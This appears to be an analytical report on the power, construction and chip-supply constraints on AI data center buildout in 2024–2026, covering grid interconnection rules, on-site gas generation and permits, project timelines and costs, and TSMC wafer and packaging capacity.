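A state rule described by ERCOT (2026) should make Texas electricity demand forecasts more reliable by basing those after 2026 on large users with signed connection agreements that meet state standards. Grid planners who count speculative requests risk building lines for data centers that never open, at other customers' expense. If they discount requests too heavily, real data centers will have to wait for lines that planners could have started earlier.

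### The mid-Atlantic and Northern Virginia

Data center developers in PJM apply to its member utilities, so PJM has had no single queue comparable to the one in Texas. Its forecasts are a better guide to expected growth. In 2025, PJM expected peak demand to rise by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for about 30 gigawatts of the increase, according to Quartz. Such a forecast is much smaller than a list of requests because planners have already removed projects they consider unlikely.

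In Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, Dominion was telling developers of sites above 100 megawatts to expect to wait up to seven years for a connection, Bloomberg reported in August 2024. That is a maximum for new requests in one of the most crowded parts of the US grid, so it is weak evidence about waits elsewhere in PJM. It does suggest that a large data center could wait close to eight years, even though the familiar eight-year figure for PJM as a whole is for power plants.

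### Connecting sooner by agreeing to interruptions

Utilities build the grid for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so most lines and plants have spare capacity the rest of the time. A data center with firm service can draw its full power even when demand peaks, so the utility may have to finish upgrades before offering that service. A data center with interruptible service can connect before the upgrades are ready, because the grid operator can order it to cut its use when the grid is under strain.

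Texas has introduced two such options. Under the first, a data center lets ERCOT reduce its power automatically whenever nearby lines are close to their limits. In return, the data center can use available grid capacity before the utility finishes the new lines. The second is for data centers that build their own generation, which ERCOT subtracts from the grid capacity they need. A 300-megawatt site with 200 megawatts of its own generation might need only 100 megawatts from the grid.

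The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, has gone furthest in shortening studies. It designed a 90-day review that covers both a large user and the generation meant to supply it, so a data center doesn't have to wait for its power plant to get through a separate queue. CSIS describes a related proposal that would give users the same 90-day study and up to five years of service while the utility completes its upgrades, if they accept interruptions during that time. FERC approved the power pool's plan for large users in January 2026, according to its *Order Regarding Intent to Act* (2026).

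A 90-day study saves about six months compared with the roughly nine months a study takes in Texas. But a site that needs a new transformer still can't connect until the transformer arrives, two and a half years after the order. The faster study helps most where the developer already has the equipment or where a substation has spare capacity, as at a closed factory.

*Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University, estimates how much new demand US grids could serve with the room they have outside peak hours. It puts the figure at 76 gigawatts if the new users cut their yearly consumption by an average of 0.25%, and at 126 gigawatts if they cut it by 1%. For a site that runs at full power all year, a 0.25% cut equals about 22 hours of complete shutdown, though in practice the cuts would be partial and spread over more hours.

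By comparison, all the AI chips sold by January 2026 needed a little over 10 gigawatts. A data center could get through most of the cuts by running backup generators or pausing non-urgent work. But Norris and colleagues compared total demand in each region with the highest demand its power system had already served. They did not check whether particular lines could carry the power to particular sites, and every new site would still need a substation and transformers. So their 76 gigawatts is better read as the new demand that existing power plants could supply than as the amount utilities could connect within a year or two.

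### Federal rules in late 2026

States have traditionally regulated how utilities serve their customers, while FERC regulates transmission between states. Data centers are now so large that they affect both local service and interstate transmission. In October 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, asked FERC to consider common rules for sites of 20 megawatts or more, which would have let developers use the same process in every region.

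In June 2026, FERC instead ordered each regional grid operator under its authority to justify its rules for large users or propose better ones. According to Willkie's *FERC directs grid operators to reform procedures for large loads* (2026), the orders set no single national standard, but FERC told operators what it expected to see. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that the agency would impose its own solutions if the operators failed to act, according to Howland's *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (2026). Most of the Texas grid falls outside FERC's authority.

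PJM's experience shows how hard it is to write rules that regulators will accept. It wanted to be able to cut off large users first in an emergency unless they brought matching new generation. FERC rejected most of that plan in October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). A month later, PJM proposed studying large users and power plants together in a one-year review. Other operators' filings focused on flexible demand, users that bring their own capacity, and clearer costs (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). They filed these proposals on November 16, so developers can't yet rely on them.

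If FERC accepts PJM's proposal, data centers there would have a predictable study time for the first time, although at one year it would be four times as long as the Southwest Power Pool's. *A Framework for Streamlining Large Load Interconnection*, by Powell, Siddiqui and colleagues (2026) at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, recommended a similar approach, adapting reforms from the power-plant queue for large users. FERC adopted the main reforms for power plants in 2023, but in July 2026 Berkeley Lab still considered it too early to judge their full effect.

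A data center that connects beside an existing power plant is still subject to these rules. Taking the plant's output leaves less for everyone else, so FERC ruled in December 2025 that existing PJM plants can't withdraw that capacity until the upgrades needed for reliability are in service. The plants must also pay for the upgrades, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*. Texas law also protects the grid's access during emergencies to plants that existed before September 2025, but this restriction doesn't apply to a data center that comes with a new plant.

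### Ireland's stricter approach

Ireland ran into limits on grid connections earlier than most of the United States. Data centers used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, according to its Central Statistics Office. By then EirGrid, the national grid operator, had effectively stopped accepting new data centers around Dublin, where it expected to have no spare capacity before 2028. A developer who wanted a Dublin site could not have gotten a grid connection sooner by offering to pay more.

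In December 2025 the Irish energy regulator, the CRU, began allowing new data centers to connect to the grid again if they provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match their demand. PJM had tried to encourage something similar by threatening to interrupt power to users without new generation. The CRU could require it because it regulates connections for the whole country, while the division of authority between FERC and the states hindered PJM's plan. The Irish rule shortens the wait for the grid, but developers then have to wait for generators or batteries.

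## Building the site and generating power on it

The largest AI sites that broke ground in 2024 and 2025 need between 15 months and a little over three years to reach full size. Some developers shorten the wait by making their own electricity, but then they have to get generators, a gas supply and usually a state or county air permit.

### From groundbreaking to full power

Epoch AI estimates construction dates from satellite images, permits and company statements. The table counts months from the first visible work on the site. It lists IT power, which covers only the computers. Cooling and other equipment typically add about 30%.

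| Site | Work began | First computers running | Full power |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Colossus 1, Memphis | April 2024 | 35 MW after less than 4 months | 340 MW after 15 months |
| xAI, Colossus 2, Memphis | February 2025 | 239 MW after 8 months | 1,531 MW after 24 months (forecast) |
| OpenAI, Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | 103 MW after 16 months | 824 MW after 29 months |
| Anthropic, New Carlisle, Indiana | February 2024 | 398 MW after 16 months | 1,037 MW after 32 months |
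| OpenAI, Shackelford County, Texas | Third quarter of 2025 | None by July 2026 | 1,400 MW after about 39 months (forecast) |

xAI saved time at both of its sites by starting with an existing building. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) shows 946 megawatts running there less than 16 months after crews began clearing land. By November 2026 the figure was 1,246 megawatts, more than at any other known AI data center, according to Epoch AI.

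According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) and *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026), both sites went from bare land to their first computers in 16 months, but Amazon opened seven buildings at once at New Carlisle, Indiana, while Abilene opened one. Epoch AI expects the 14 buildings Amazon is adding at New Carlisle to take about 22 months from visible foundations to operation. In Shackelford County, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) found no computers running in July, and its *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) projects completion at the end of 2028.

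These times don't include anything the developer did before clearing the land. Most large data centers that opened in 2024 and 2025 had secured their power in 2022 and 2023, according to *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025). A company that starts today without a power supply will probably wait longer than the times in the table.

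Projects also slip when they are nearly finished. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) forecast that New Carlisle would reach one gigawatt of total power, including cooling, in January 2026, Colossus 2 in February and Abilene in July. Epoch AI's later estimates imply that New Carlisle reached it in March, Colossus 2 between April and June, and Abilene around November. These delays of two to four months affected some of the best-funded construction projects in the world, on a forecast made less than a year ahead.

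### What sets the pace of construction

The shell (the frame, walls and roof) takes less than half the construction time. At Abilene, crews began clearing land around the start of June 2024 and finished the first shell in December, according to Cleanview, a company that tracks energy and data center projects. The computers were fully running nine months later. During those months, workers installed chillers, power equipment and network cables, and Oracle began delivering racks of chips in June 2025.

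Epoch AI normally allows 150 days between a finished roof and a working data center, but only if the cooling and power equipment are ready. At New Carlisle, four buildings took more than seven months, and two others took about nine because their generators and cooling units were unfinished when the roofs were done. New Carlisle cools its chips with outside air and needs no large chillers, so a site with a more elaborate cooling system could take longer.

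Much of the work after the roof goes on is electrical. Electricians account for about 30% of the hours worked on a data center site, according to Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, also from SemiAnalysis. They expect the industry to be 288,000 workers short in 2027. A developer can speed up its site by paying more to hire electricians away from another project, which then slows down.

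Developers can also have the mechanical and electrical systems built in factories. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that this cuts labor on the site by about 63%, and licensed electricians' hours there by about 85%. Factory workers still have to do some of that work, but they can start before the building's shell is finished, and fewer of them need an electrician's license.

Local governments can stop a project before construction begins. Lordstown, Ohio, banned future data centers after OpenAI's partners had chosen a site there, and residents opposed another OpenAI site in Michigan. A developer facing a ban can do little with more money except pay for a site elsewhere.

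### xAI's first Memphis site

Utilities suggested to xAI that powering its first large group of chips would take years, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*. xAI instead took over a former Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) dates the start of work to April 24, 2024. The site had 35 megawatts of computers running by August 11 and 139 megawatts by September 2, a little over four months after work began.

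xAI got its electricity from generators that other companies already owned. It rented 16-megawatt turbines from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, each small enough to travel by ordinary truck, and 34 truck-mounted units with piston engines from VoltaGrid. Pandey and colleagues point out that renting let xAI skip the wait for new equipment. The speed depended on rental fleets that manufacturers had built earlier for other customers, and those fleets were small. A second company trying the same thing that summer would have found fewer machines, and ten companies could not have done it at all.

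The generators were hard to run alongside AI chips because power demand jumps up and down when thousands of chips start and stop a calculation together. At Colossus 1, demand swung by 10–20 megawatts several times a second, and Holbrook and colleagues report that swings like these wear out turbine shafts. xAI installed 150 megawatts of Tesla batteries, which absorb power when demand drops and release it when demand jumps.

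The site got grid power later, and by May 2025 it was drawing 150 megawatts from the local utility and had asked for another 150. Based on satellite images, Cleanview believes it now has all 300. xAI has since removed many of the temporary turbines and kept 12, with a combined capacity of about 198 megawatts. The generators therefore gave xAI power for most of a year in which a conventional project would have had none while it waited for the grid.

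They also caused a long dispute over air pollution. Aerial photographs showed as many as 35 turbines on the site, but the permit covered only 15. The permit was issued in July 2025, about a year after the first generators arrived, and the Southern Environmental Law Center appealed it.

For Colossus 2, xAI put the power plant in nearby Southaven, Mississippi, where the state let trailer-mounted turbines run for up to 12 months without an air permit. Environmental and civil rights groups sued in April 2026, arguing that federal law treats the turbines as stationary and so requires permits. Cleanview counted 59 turbines there in mid-May. When the NAACP asked a court to shut them down, xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. The challenge to Mississippi's exemption was still in federal court in September. If the groups win, developers elsewhere will find it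 harder to start generating power before they have a permit.

### Ways to make power on site

Most on-site plants burn natural gas, but the machines vary greatly in size and in how long a buyer waits for them.

| Type | Size of one unit | Quoted wait |
|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbine | About 400 MW | 3–7 years |
| Aircraft-derived turbine | 30–115 MW | 18–36 months |
| Small industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | 12–36 months |
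| Piston engine | 0.5–20 MW | 15–24 months |
| Fuel cells | Small modules in groups of any size | About 90 days |

The waits for small turbines and engines date from December 2025. Those for large turbines and fuel cells come from Rabobank, a Dutch bank.

**Large turbines** use the least fuel, especially in a combined-cycle plant, where the gas turbine's exhaust heat also drives a steam turbine. GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, made this argument in October 2025 (S&P Global, 2025). But data centers compete with utilities worldwide for these turbines. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, June 2026) put the wait at three to four years, compared with about 18 months in normal times. A combined-cycle plant then takes about two years to build. By September, the first open delivery slots for turbines were past 2030, according to Holbrook and colleagues, who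 did not separate large turbines from small ones.

**Aircraft-derived turbines** are jet engines adapted to drive a generator. They cost $1,700–2,000 per kilowatt, including installation. Crews can install one in two to four weeks, so nearly all of the wait is for the factory to deliver it. S&P Global put the wait at 12–18 months in October 2025, and Pandey and colleagues put it at 18–36 months two months later. The two estimates may cover different models, but both sources reported that waits were getting longer.

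**Small industrial turbines** work the same way but are designed for use on the ground. They run cooler and cost slightly less, at $1,500–1,800 per kilowatt. A used or refurbished one can arrive in under a year. The scarcest parts for both kinds of small turbine are the blades, each grown as a single crystal of nickel alloy, and the ceramic cores that shape them.

**Piston engines** resemble very large car engines and cost $1,700–2,000 per kilowatt. They run cooler than turbines, so manufacturers can make most of the parts from ordinary cast iron, steel and aluminum. Installing the larger models can take ten months. The smaller ones go in faster, but a site needs many of them, and each needs regular servicing. Vantage, which is building OpenAI's Shackelford County site, ordered more than 670 engines to supply 2.58 gigawatts, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking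 Longer and Costing More*.

**Fuel cells** turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, so they emit much less of the pollution that air permits limit. Bloom Energy makes nearly all the fuel cells on order for data centers. Customers can buy the power rather than the equipment, as the cloud company Nebius does under a ten-year agreement for 328 megawatts. The 90-day wait may not apply to the largest projects. OpenAI's partners want 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells for Project Jupiter, a site in New Mexico, and nobody has run such a plant at close to that scale. The plant would need supercapacitors, which store energy for short bursts, with a combined output of roughly 1.6 gigawatts. The largest existing installation has 58 megawatts.

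**Solar panels with batteries** need neither gas nor an air permit, and the equipment is easier to get. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the US to add more than 20 gigawatts of solar and more than 20 gigawatts of batteries a year. But it is difficult to build a system big enough for a large data center. Crusoe, the company building the Abilene site, runs a small data center in Nevada on 12 megawatts of solar and 63 megawatt-hours of used car batteries, with the grid as backup. The data center was available 99.2% of the time over seven months.

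A one-gigawatt data center running only on solar panels and batteries would need at least four gigawatts of panels, if they averaged a quarter of their rated output over the year. It would also need 14,000 megawatt-hours of storage to get through a 14-hour night, about 220 times as much as the site in Nevada has, and more for cloudy weeks. The land and batteries would be very expensive, so developers mostly use batteries to steady the power from a gas plant. Liberty Energy, which builds such plants, says battery capacity averages half of gas capacity at its data center clients' sites.

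A complete off-grid plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT power, far more than a gigawatt of generators alone, because it must also power the cooling and needs batteries, switchgear and spare generators. The US grid is available about 99.93% of the time, with around six hours of outages a year. An off-grid site can match that only by buying more generators than it normally uses. Some AI companies accept lower reliability instead. Meta aims for 99% availability at many of its AI data centers, which allows more than 87 hours of downtime a year.

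### Turbine makers' order books

GE Vernova (2025) told investors that its orders and reservations for gas turbines grew from 55 to 62 gigawatts in the third quarter of 2025. By the middle of 2026 they had reached 116 gigawatts, with delivery scheduled for 2031 (Jaffe, 2026). Siemens Energy had 69 gigawatts on order and Mitsubishi 35, so the three companies had promised about 220 gigawatts in total.

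Strazik told investors that GE Vernova had shipped three gigawatts in the latest quarter and signed agreements for 20. At that rate of shipment, the company would need almost ten years to clear its order book. To clear it by the end of 2031, it would have to ship about 21 gigawatts a year, 75% more than the current rate of 12. GE Vernova began expanding before the latest orders arrived. In October 2025, Utility Dive reported that the company had added hundreds of manufacturing workers and machines.

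The expansion is small compared with the orders, which rose 87% in nine months. All three manufacturers went through a gas boom in the early 2000s that ended badly. According to Cleanview, they said they did not plan to increase production much and raised prices instead. TSMC and the memory makers have been cautious for much the same reason.

Engine makers are growing faster. Caterpillar is nearly tripling its output of large engines from the 2024 level, and INNIO, which makes the Jenbacher engines that VoltaGrid uses, expects to go from 3.5 gigawatts a year in 2025 to about 10 by 2030. INNIO's expected growth works out to about 23% a year, which is fast for heavy industry but much slower than the growth in AI computing power.

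Some turbine orders are speculative, as are many requests for grid connections. Holbrook and colleagues found buyers who had paid deposits on turbines but had no data center for them, as well as orders left over from failed projects. Holders of these orders can sell their places in line. In one sale, the buyer paid 16% more than the factory price, or 46% more with all costs included, for a turbine that would arrive within a couple of years instead of about five.

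### Air permits and gas pipelines

US regulators judge a power plant by its potential to emit, which is the pollution it would produce by running at full capacity for a year. For most gas plants of the kind data centers use, the threshold for a full federal review is 250 tons a year of any one pollutant. The review includes air-quality modeling and public comment, and by law the regulator has a year to decide after it receives a complete application. The threshold is much lower in areas with polluted air, such as Dallas and Houston, where it is 25 tons.

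With good pollution controls, a gas plant might emit 0.1 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour. A 250-megawatt plant running all year would then emit:

250,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.1 g = 219 metric tons, or about 241 US tons

That is just under the limit, so even a clean one-gigawatt plant far exceeds it unless the developer accepts a cap on how much the plant runs.

Project Jupiter's developer tried to stay under the limit by splitting the plant in two and capping each half at just below 250 tons. New Mexico's environment department objected that it could not enforce caps so close to the limit. The developer lowered them to 245 tons, but more than 7,000 people submitted comments and the department agreed to hold a hearing. In April 2026 the developer switched from turbines to fuel cells, which should emit about 37 tons, but in August the state's supreme court paused the permit process.

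The same project has been waiting for gas. Its pipeline was due in August 2026, but by then it still had no approved route. The pipeline company now says February 2027, and Holbrook and colleagues expect April or May. Even a 13-mile pipeline in Louisiana, which will supply a utility's plants, needs 19 months from federal filing to first gas.

Texas approves both pipelines and power plants faster. A pipeline that stays inside the state mainly needs one state agency's approval, and Cleanview reports that Texas approved Crusoe's 360-megawatt plant at Abilene six days after the company applied. But Pandey and colleagues warn that even in Texas an air permit can take a year or more.

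### What a buyer will pay to avoid a delay

Epoch AI estimates that a data center with one gigawatt of server power costs about $44 billion, of which $30 billion goes to chips and other IT hardware and $14 billion to everything else. If the hardware lasts five years and the rest lasts 15, the hardware costs $6 billion a year and the rest $0.9 billion, ignoring interest.

With cooling, the site needs about 1.3 gigawatts. If it runs at full power all year, it uses:

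1,300 MW × 8,760 hours = 11.4 million MWh

Rabobank estimates that grid power costs data centers $90–95 per megawatt-hour and on-site power costs $100–165. Even at the top of that range, on-site power costs less than twice as much as grid power.

| Yearly cost for 1 GW of servers | Normal power price ($92.50) | Doubled price ($185) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and other IT hardware | $6.0 billion | $6.0 billion |
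| Building and other equipment | $0.9 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Electricity | $1.1 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Total | $8.0 billion | $9.0 billion |

Electricity makes up 13% of the total cost at its normal price, so doubling that price raises the total by about 13%. Rabobank similarly estimates the share at 10–15%. The real share may be lower, since Epoch AI finds that data centers typically use only 60–80% of their capacity.

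If the developer has already bought the chips, each month without power wastes about $500 million of their value, assuming they last five years. Paying double for electricity costs about $1.1 billion a year, roughly what the developer loses when the chips sit idle for two months. A developer facing a one-year wait for a grid connection would gladly pay double.

The case for starting early is weaker if the developer can put off buying the chips, because a delay then costs it only the profit it would have made. Pandey and colleagues estimated that a cloud company could earn $10–12 billion a year from a gigawatt. After $8 billion in costs, that leaves $2–4 billion, and doubling the power price reduces it to $1–3 billion. Starting a year early is still worthwhile, but by much less. The developer also needs to rent the generators, resell them or use them for many years, because it would lose money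 if it spent $5 billion on a power plant and scrapped it after a year.

AI developers can earn more from a gigawatt than the cloud companies that rent it to them. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 1.7 times what it spent on computing and infrastructure. At that ratio, a gigawatt that rents for $11 billion a year brings in about $19 billion. Holbrook and colleagues claim that serving AI models can bring in $100 billion a year per gigawatt, enough to pay for a power plant in about 20 days. That is too high for an average, but developers could easily afford expensive electricity even at $19 billion.

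The premium can be large, as it was at Abilene. Crusoe's chief executive said its data centers cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt with their gas plants, while Cleanview puts an ordinary building with a power connection at $9–11 billion. Neither figure includes chips. OpenAI still did not get the result it wanted. Abilene's third and fourth buildings opened late, the site lost power or cooling for days at a time during its first winter, and Amazon's New Carlisle site, which runs on grid power, reached a gigawatt months earlier. But developers without a grid connection don't have that option.

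Paying more for generating equipment adds to supply only while someone has spare equipment or can build more. In 2024, xAI rented turbines that had been idle, which increased the country's supply of electricity for AI. By 2026, anyone who wanted a large turbine before 2030 usually had to buy another customer's delivery slot. Every AI company can afford to pay double for power, so bidding for the same turbines raises the price, and most of the gain goes to whoever holds the slots.

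### Whether turbines only move the queue

On-site power may only replace the wait for a utility connection with a wait for turbines. A developer who ordered a large turbine in late 2026 would get it in 2031 and still have to build the plant. By then, most utilities could have connected the site.

The objection is much weaker for smaller equipment, because a data center can run on almost any machine that makes electricity. Meta's plant in Ohio combines five types of turbine and engine, apparently because those were the ones it could get in time. According to Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, Crusoe ordered $1.25 billion of turbines from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power generator. The number of manufacturers with large orders from off-grid data centers rose from 12 in December 2025 to 22 nine months later. Many of the 22 make engines, which utilities rarely want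 and which don't require the special alloys that turbine makers use.

When developers can't get enough of one type of machine or can't get a permit for it, they can often switch to another. Nebius had planned to use ship engines in New Jersey but switched to fuel cells after it could not get an air permit. A buyer who accepts any of these machines probably waits one to two years for a large new plant, which is much shorter than the wait for a large turbine and shorter than many waits for a grid connection.

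Some equipment has no such substitutes. Every on-site plant needs switchgear, and most need transformers, which data centers and utilities are also trying to buy. Holbrook and colleagues think this equipment is becoming a bigger obstacle than the generators. Engines also need electricians, so the power plant competes with the data center beside it for workers.

Little on-site power is running yet. Thomas found 59 US projects with plans for about 90 gigawatts. About two gigawatts were operating in mid-2026, three-quarters of that at xAI's two sites. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 gigawatts of binding equipment orders, which suggests that most buyers are serious. But a signed order doesn't guarantee gas or a permit, and Thomas expects only about three gigawatts to be running by the end of 2026. For the end of 2027, the estimate ranges from 5 gigawatts, if permits keep causing delays, to 13,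 if every project with a tenant opens on time.

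## How supply has responded to the AI boom, and which input is scarcest

TSMC publishes more detailed forecasts and results than the other suppliers, so comparing its forecasts for 2026 with its results is the best test of how much supply responded to unexpected demand.

### TSMC's forecasts for 2026

In January 2026, TSMC expected its revenue to grow by close to 30% that year. It raised this forecast to more than 30% in April, slightly above 40% in July and about 44% in October, the third increase of the year according to 黃 (2026), in *台積電法說》全年營收成長上修至44%！AI需求、2奈米擴產與毛利率展望 8要點一次看*. TSMC had said that its 2026 spending would add almost nothing to output that year, so new investment can't explain the increases.

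TSMC's revenue in 2025 was $122 billion, so the January forecast implied about $159 billion for 2026 and the October forecast about $176 billion. In January, TSMC gave a quarterly forecast only for the first quarter, with a midpoint of $35.2 billion. From there, revenue had to grow by 8% a quarter to reach $159 billion for the year. The table compares that steady path with the results.

| Quarter of 2026 | Path implied in January | Result | Difference |
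|---|---|---|---|
| First | $35.2 billion | $35.9 billion | 2% |
| Second | $38.0 billion | $40.2 billion | 6% |
| Third | $41.1 billion | $46.7 billion | 14% |
| Fourth | $44.3 billion | $53.3 billion (October forecast) | 20% |

The difference grew from 2% to 20% within the year. This fits a delayed response, since extra wafers spend months in the fab. But TSMC's January forecast may also have been too low from the start. A year earlier, TSMC had forecast growth in the mid-20s and achieved 35.9%, which put revenue about 9% above the forecast, compared with 11% for 2026. TSMC may be cautious every January, or demand may have surprised it two years in a row. Both are likely, so TSMC would probably have produced part of the 11% anyway.

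### More wafers, or more money for each wafer

TSMC's revenue rises when it ships more wafers or earns more from each one:

1 + revenue growth = (1 + growth in wafers) × (1 + growth in revenue per wafer)

TSMC shipped 15.0 million wafers in 2025, up from 12.9 million in 2024, according to its *Quarterly Management Report* (2026). It shipped 4.17 million in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 3.26 million a year earlier, according to slides from TSMC (2026). Its revenue in dollars rose by 40.6% over the same 12 months, according to StorageNewsletter's *TSMC* (2026).

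| Period | Revenue | Wafers shipped | Revenue per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 to 2025 | +36% | +16% | +17% |
| First quarter of 2025 to first quarter of 2026 | +41% | +28% | +10% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to first quarter of 2026 | +8% | +2% | +6% |

These counts cover every kind of wafer TSMC makes, including those for cars and household electronics, so they don't show how many went to AI. Total shipments rose 25% between the first and third quarters of 2025, then only 2% over the next two quarters. Some of that pattern may be seasonal, but it also fits what happened on the 3-nanometer process, where TSMC started 2025 with idle machines and ended the year with almost none.

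TSMC has historically expanded its total capacity by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*). If capacity grew by 7% in 2025, TSMC must have used its machines about 9% more intensively to ship 16% more wafers. More than half of the additional wafers would then have come from equipment it already had.

Revenue per wafer rose partly because of packaging, which brings in money without adding to the wafer count. Huang, TSMC's chief financial officer, said in January that advanced packaging made up about 8% of revenue in 2024 and slightly over 10% in 2025. Excluding it lowers the 2025 increase in revenue per wafer from 17% to about 14%. The rest came from higher prices and a shift toward more expensive processes, which TSMC's published figures don't separate. MacroMicro (2026), an economic data company, attributes part of the growth in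 early 2026 to price increases on advanced processes. Huang said that in recent years price increases had only just covered the rising cost of tools, materials and labor.

The shift toward newer processes mattered more later in 2026. If wafer sales grew in line with total revenue, revenue from the 2-nanometer process rose from about $1.2 billion in the second quarter to $3.7 billion in the third. That increase was nearly 40% of TSMC's growth between the two quarters. The 3-nanometer process provided about half, while 5-nanometer revenue hardly changed. Much of this growth was already coming before demand exceeded the forecast, because TSMC had spent years preparing the 2-nanometer process.

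### How many of the wafers were a surprise

*TSMC postQ* (Qasim and Tyagi, 2026) compares TSMC's second-quarter results with the average analyst forecast collected by Visible Alpha, a financial data service. TSMC shipped 4.8% more wafers than forecast and used 96.6% of its capacity, compared with a forecast of about 92.6%. That difference in use raises output by 4.3%, so nearly all of the unexpected wafers came from using existing machines more. This leaves little room for another such increase, because the same machines would produce only 3.5% more at 100% of capacity.

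The average price per wafer was lower than analysts expected, partly because 2-nanometer revenue came in 51% below their forecast. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports, citing TrendForce, that both shipments and the average price rose that quarter. Both accounts can be true if analysts had expected a larger price increase. The 4.8% is probably a low estimate of the whole year's surprise, because by July the analysts had already factored in TSMC's April forecast.

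A report on the 3-nanometer process implies a somewhat higher figure. According to TrendForce (2026), citing a Taiwanese newspaper, TSMC started nearly 150,000 3-nanometer wafers a month in the first half of 2026 and could reach 180,000 by early in the fourth quarter, two to three months sooner than the market expected. If starts grew by about 5,000 a month, TSMC would have been at 165,000–170,000 by then on the expected schedule, so reaching 180,000 early means 6–9% more 3-nanometer wafers. Some of them replace 5-nanometer wafers, because TSMC has been converting 5-nanometer tools to 3-nanometer production.

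Unexpected demand therefore probably led to 5–9% more wafers by the autumn of 2026. Third-quarter revenue exceeded the path implied in January by 14%. Prices, packaging, the mix of products and TSMC's caution account for the rest of that gap.

### Packaging grew as planned and still fell short

In October 2024, Wei told investors that TSMC had more than doubled its CoWoS packaging capacity that year and would probably double it again in 2025, but still would not have enough. Capacity did roughly double in 2025. Because TSMC had already planned that increase, it is little evidence of how packaging capacity responds to news.

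Forecasts of demand were much less accurate. In June 2025 the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES considered a CoWoS shortage in 2026 unlikely. By July 2026 a shortage was limiting the growth of TSMC's customers, and Wei said that the gap between demand and packaging capacity had widened. TSMC had kept up with its expansion plan, but chip designers wanted more and larger packages than DIGITIMES had expected.

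Estimates of packaging capacity for the end of 2026 barely moved as demand grew, so packaging supply looks inelastic over one year but much more responsive over two. A company that noticed in mid-2025 that DIGITIMES was wrong had time to order and install tools by mid-2026, provided it had a building ready.

### Memory prices rose far more than output

Memory prices have risen a great deal, while output has hardly changed. SK Hynix's revenue rose by 32% between the second and third quarters of 2026. Even if the company had been expanding output by 20% a year, which would be fast given that its new fab opens only in 2027, output would have grown by less than 5% in the quarter, all of it already planned. Average revenue per unit would then have risen by about 26%, though part of that may reflect a shift to more expensive products.

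SK Hynix had a strong incentive to produce more. Its revenue rose by roughly 25 trillion won in those three months, more than the roughly 21 trillion it spent on running its entire business. If the higher price led SK Hynix to produce 1% more that quarter, the elasticity of supply was about 0.04.

TSMC kept its prices far closer to its costs than memory makers did, and left much of the shortage as unfilled orders. Its output still rose at least as much as theirs in response to demand, because it had some idle machines to use. Higher wafer prices would therefore probably have brought few extra wafers in 2026, and would mainly have changed which customers were supplied.

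### A 40% limit on data centers

A 2023 study included a guess that data centers could grow by at most 40% a year. AI data centers grew much faster than that in 2025, when the stock of AI computing power tripled. Some of the increase came from more efficient chips, but even if the average chip had done 50% more work per watt than a year earlier, the chips' power needs would still have doubled.

The 2023 guess may still hold for the industry as a whole, because most data centers do ordinary computing. If AI used a tenth of all data center capacity and doubled in a year, while the rest grew by 10%, total capacity would grow by only 19%. AI companies could then expand quickly by taking builders, electricians and equipment from other projects. This gets harder as AI's share rises. If AI used half of all capacity, the same growth rates would require the whole industry to expand by 55% in a year,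 which would exceed the guessed limit.

### The scarcest input from 2024 to 2026

The scarcest, or binding, input has changed several times since 2024.

| Period | Scarcest input | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Packaging | Four AI chip designers took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output, while its 3-nanometer fabs had idle machines |
| 2025, especially the second half | High-bandwidth memory | The designers used nearly all of the supply, but only 80–85% of CoWoS after TSMC expanded it |
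| Early 2026 | 3-nanometer wafers | The fabs were full, and cloud companies asked TSMC to deal with silicon before anything else |
| Mid-2026 | Packaging again | Wei said it was limiting customers' growth |

The evidence that memory limited supply is weakest for 2025. Buyers can use all the available memory without being held back by it if another part runs out at the same time. Memory prices later rose, which makes a real shortage more likely, but ordinary memory for phones and computers also became scarce, so not all of the increase came from AI chips.

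The last two rows may both be right, even though TSMC was still very short of 3-nanometer wafers when Wei complained about packaging. The figures in circulation probably measure the two shortages differently. An analyst on TSMC's July call estimated that customers were getting 67–77 of every 100 wafers they wanted. If TSMC and its partners could package only 90% of those, customers would end up with chips from 60–69 wafers. Packaging would then be the binding input, even though the gap in wafers was much larger. More packaging would increase the number of chips by 11% before wafers set the limit again.

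Relieving one shortage therefore raises chip output less than it did in 2024. When TSMC expanded packaging that year, its idle fabs could supply more wafers. By 2026 the industry was close to its limit in wafers, packaging, memory and substrates at once. AI agents have also increased demand for ordinary processors in AI data centers, and TSMC makes nearly all of those on the same leading-edge processes as AI chips.

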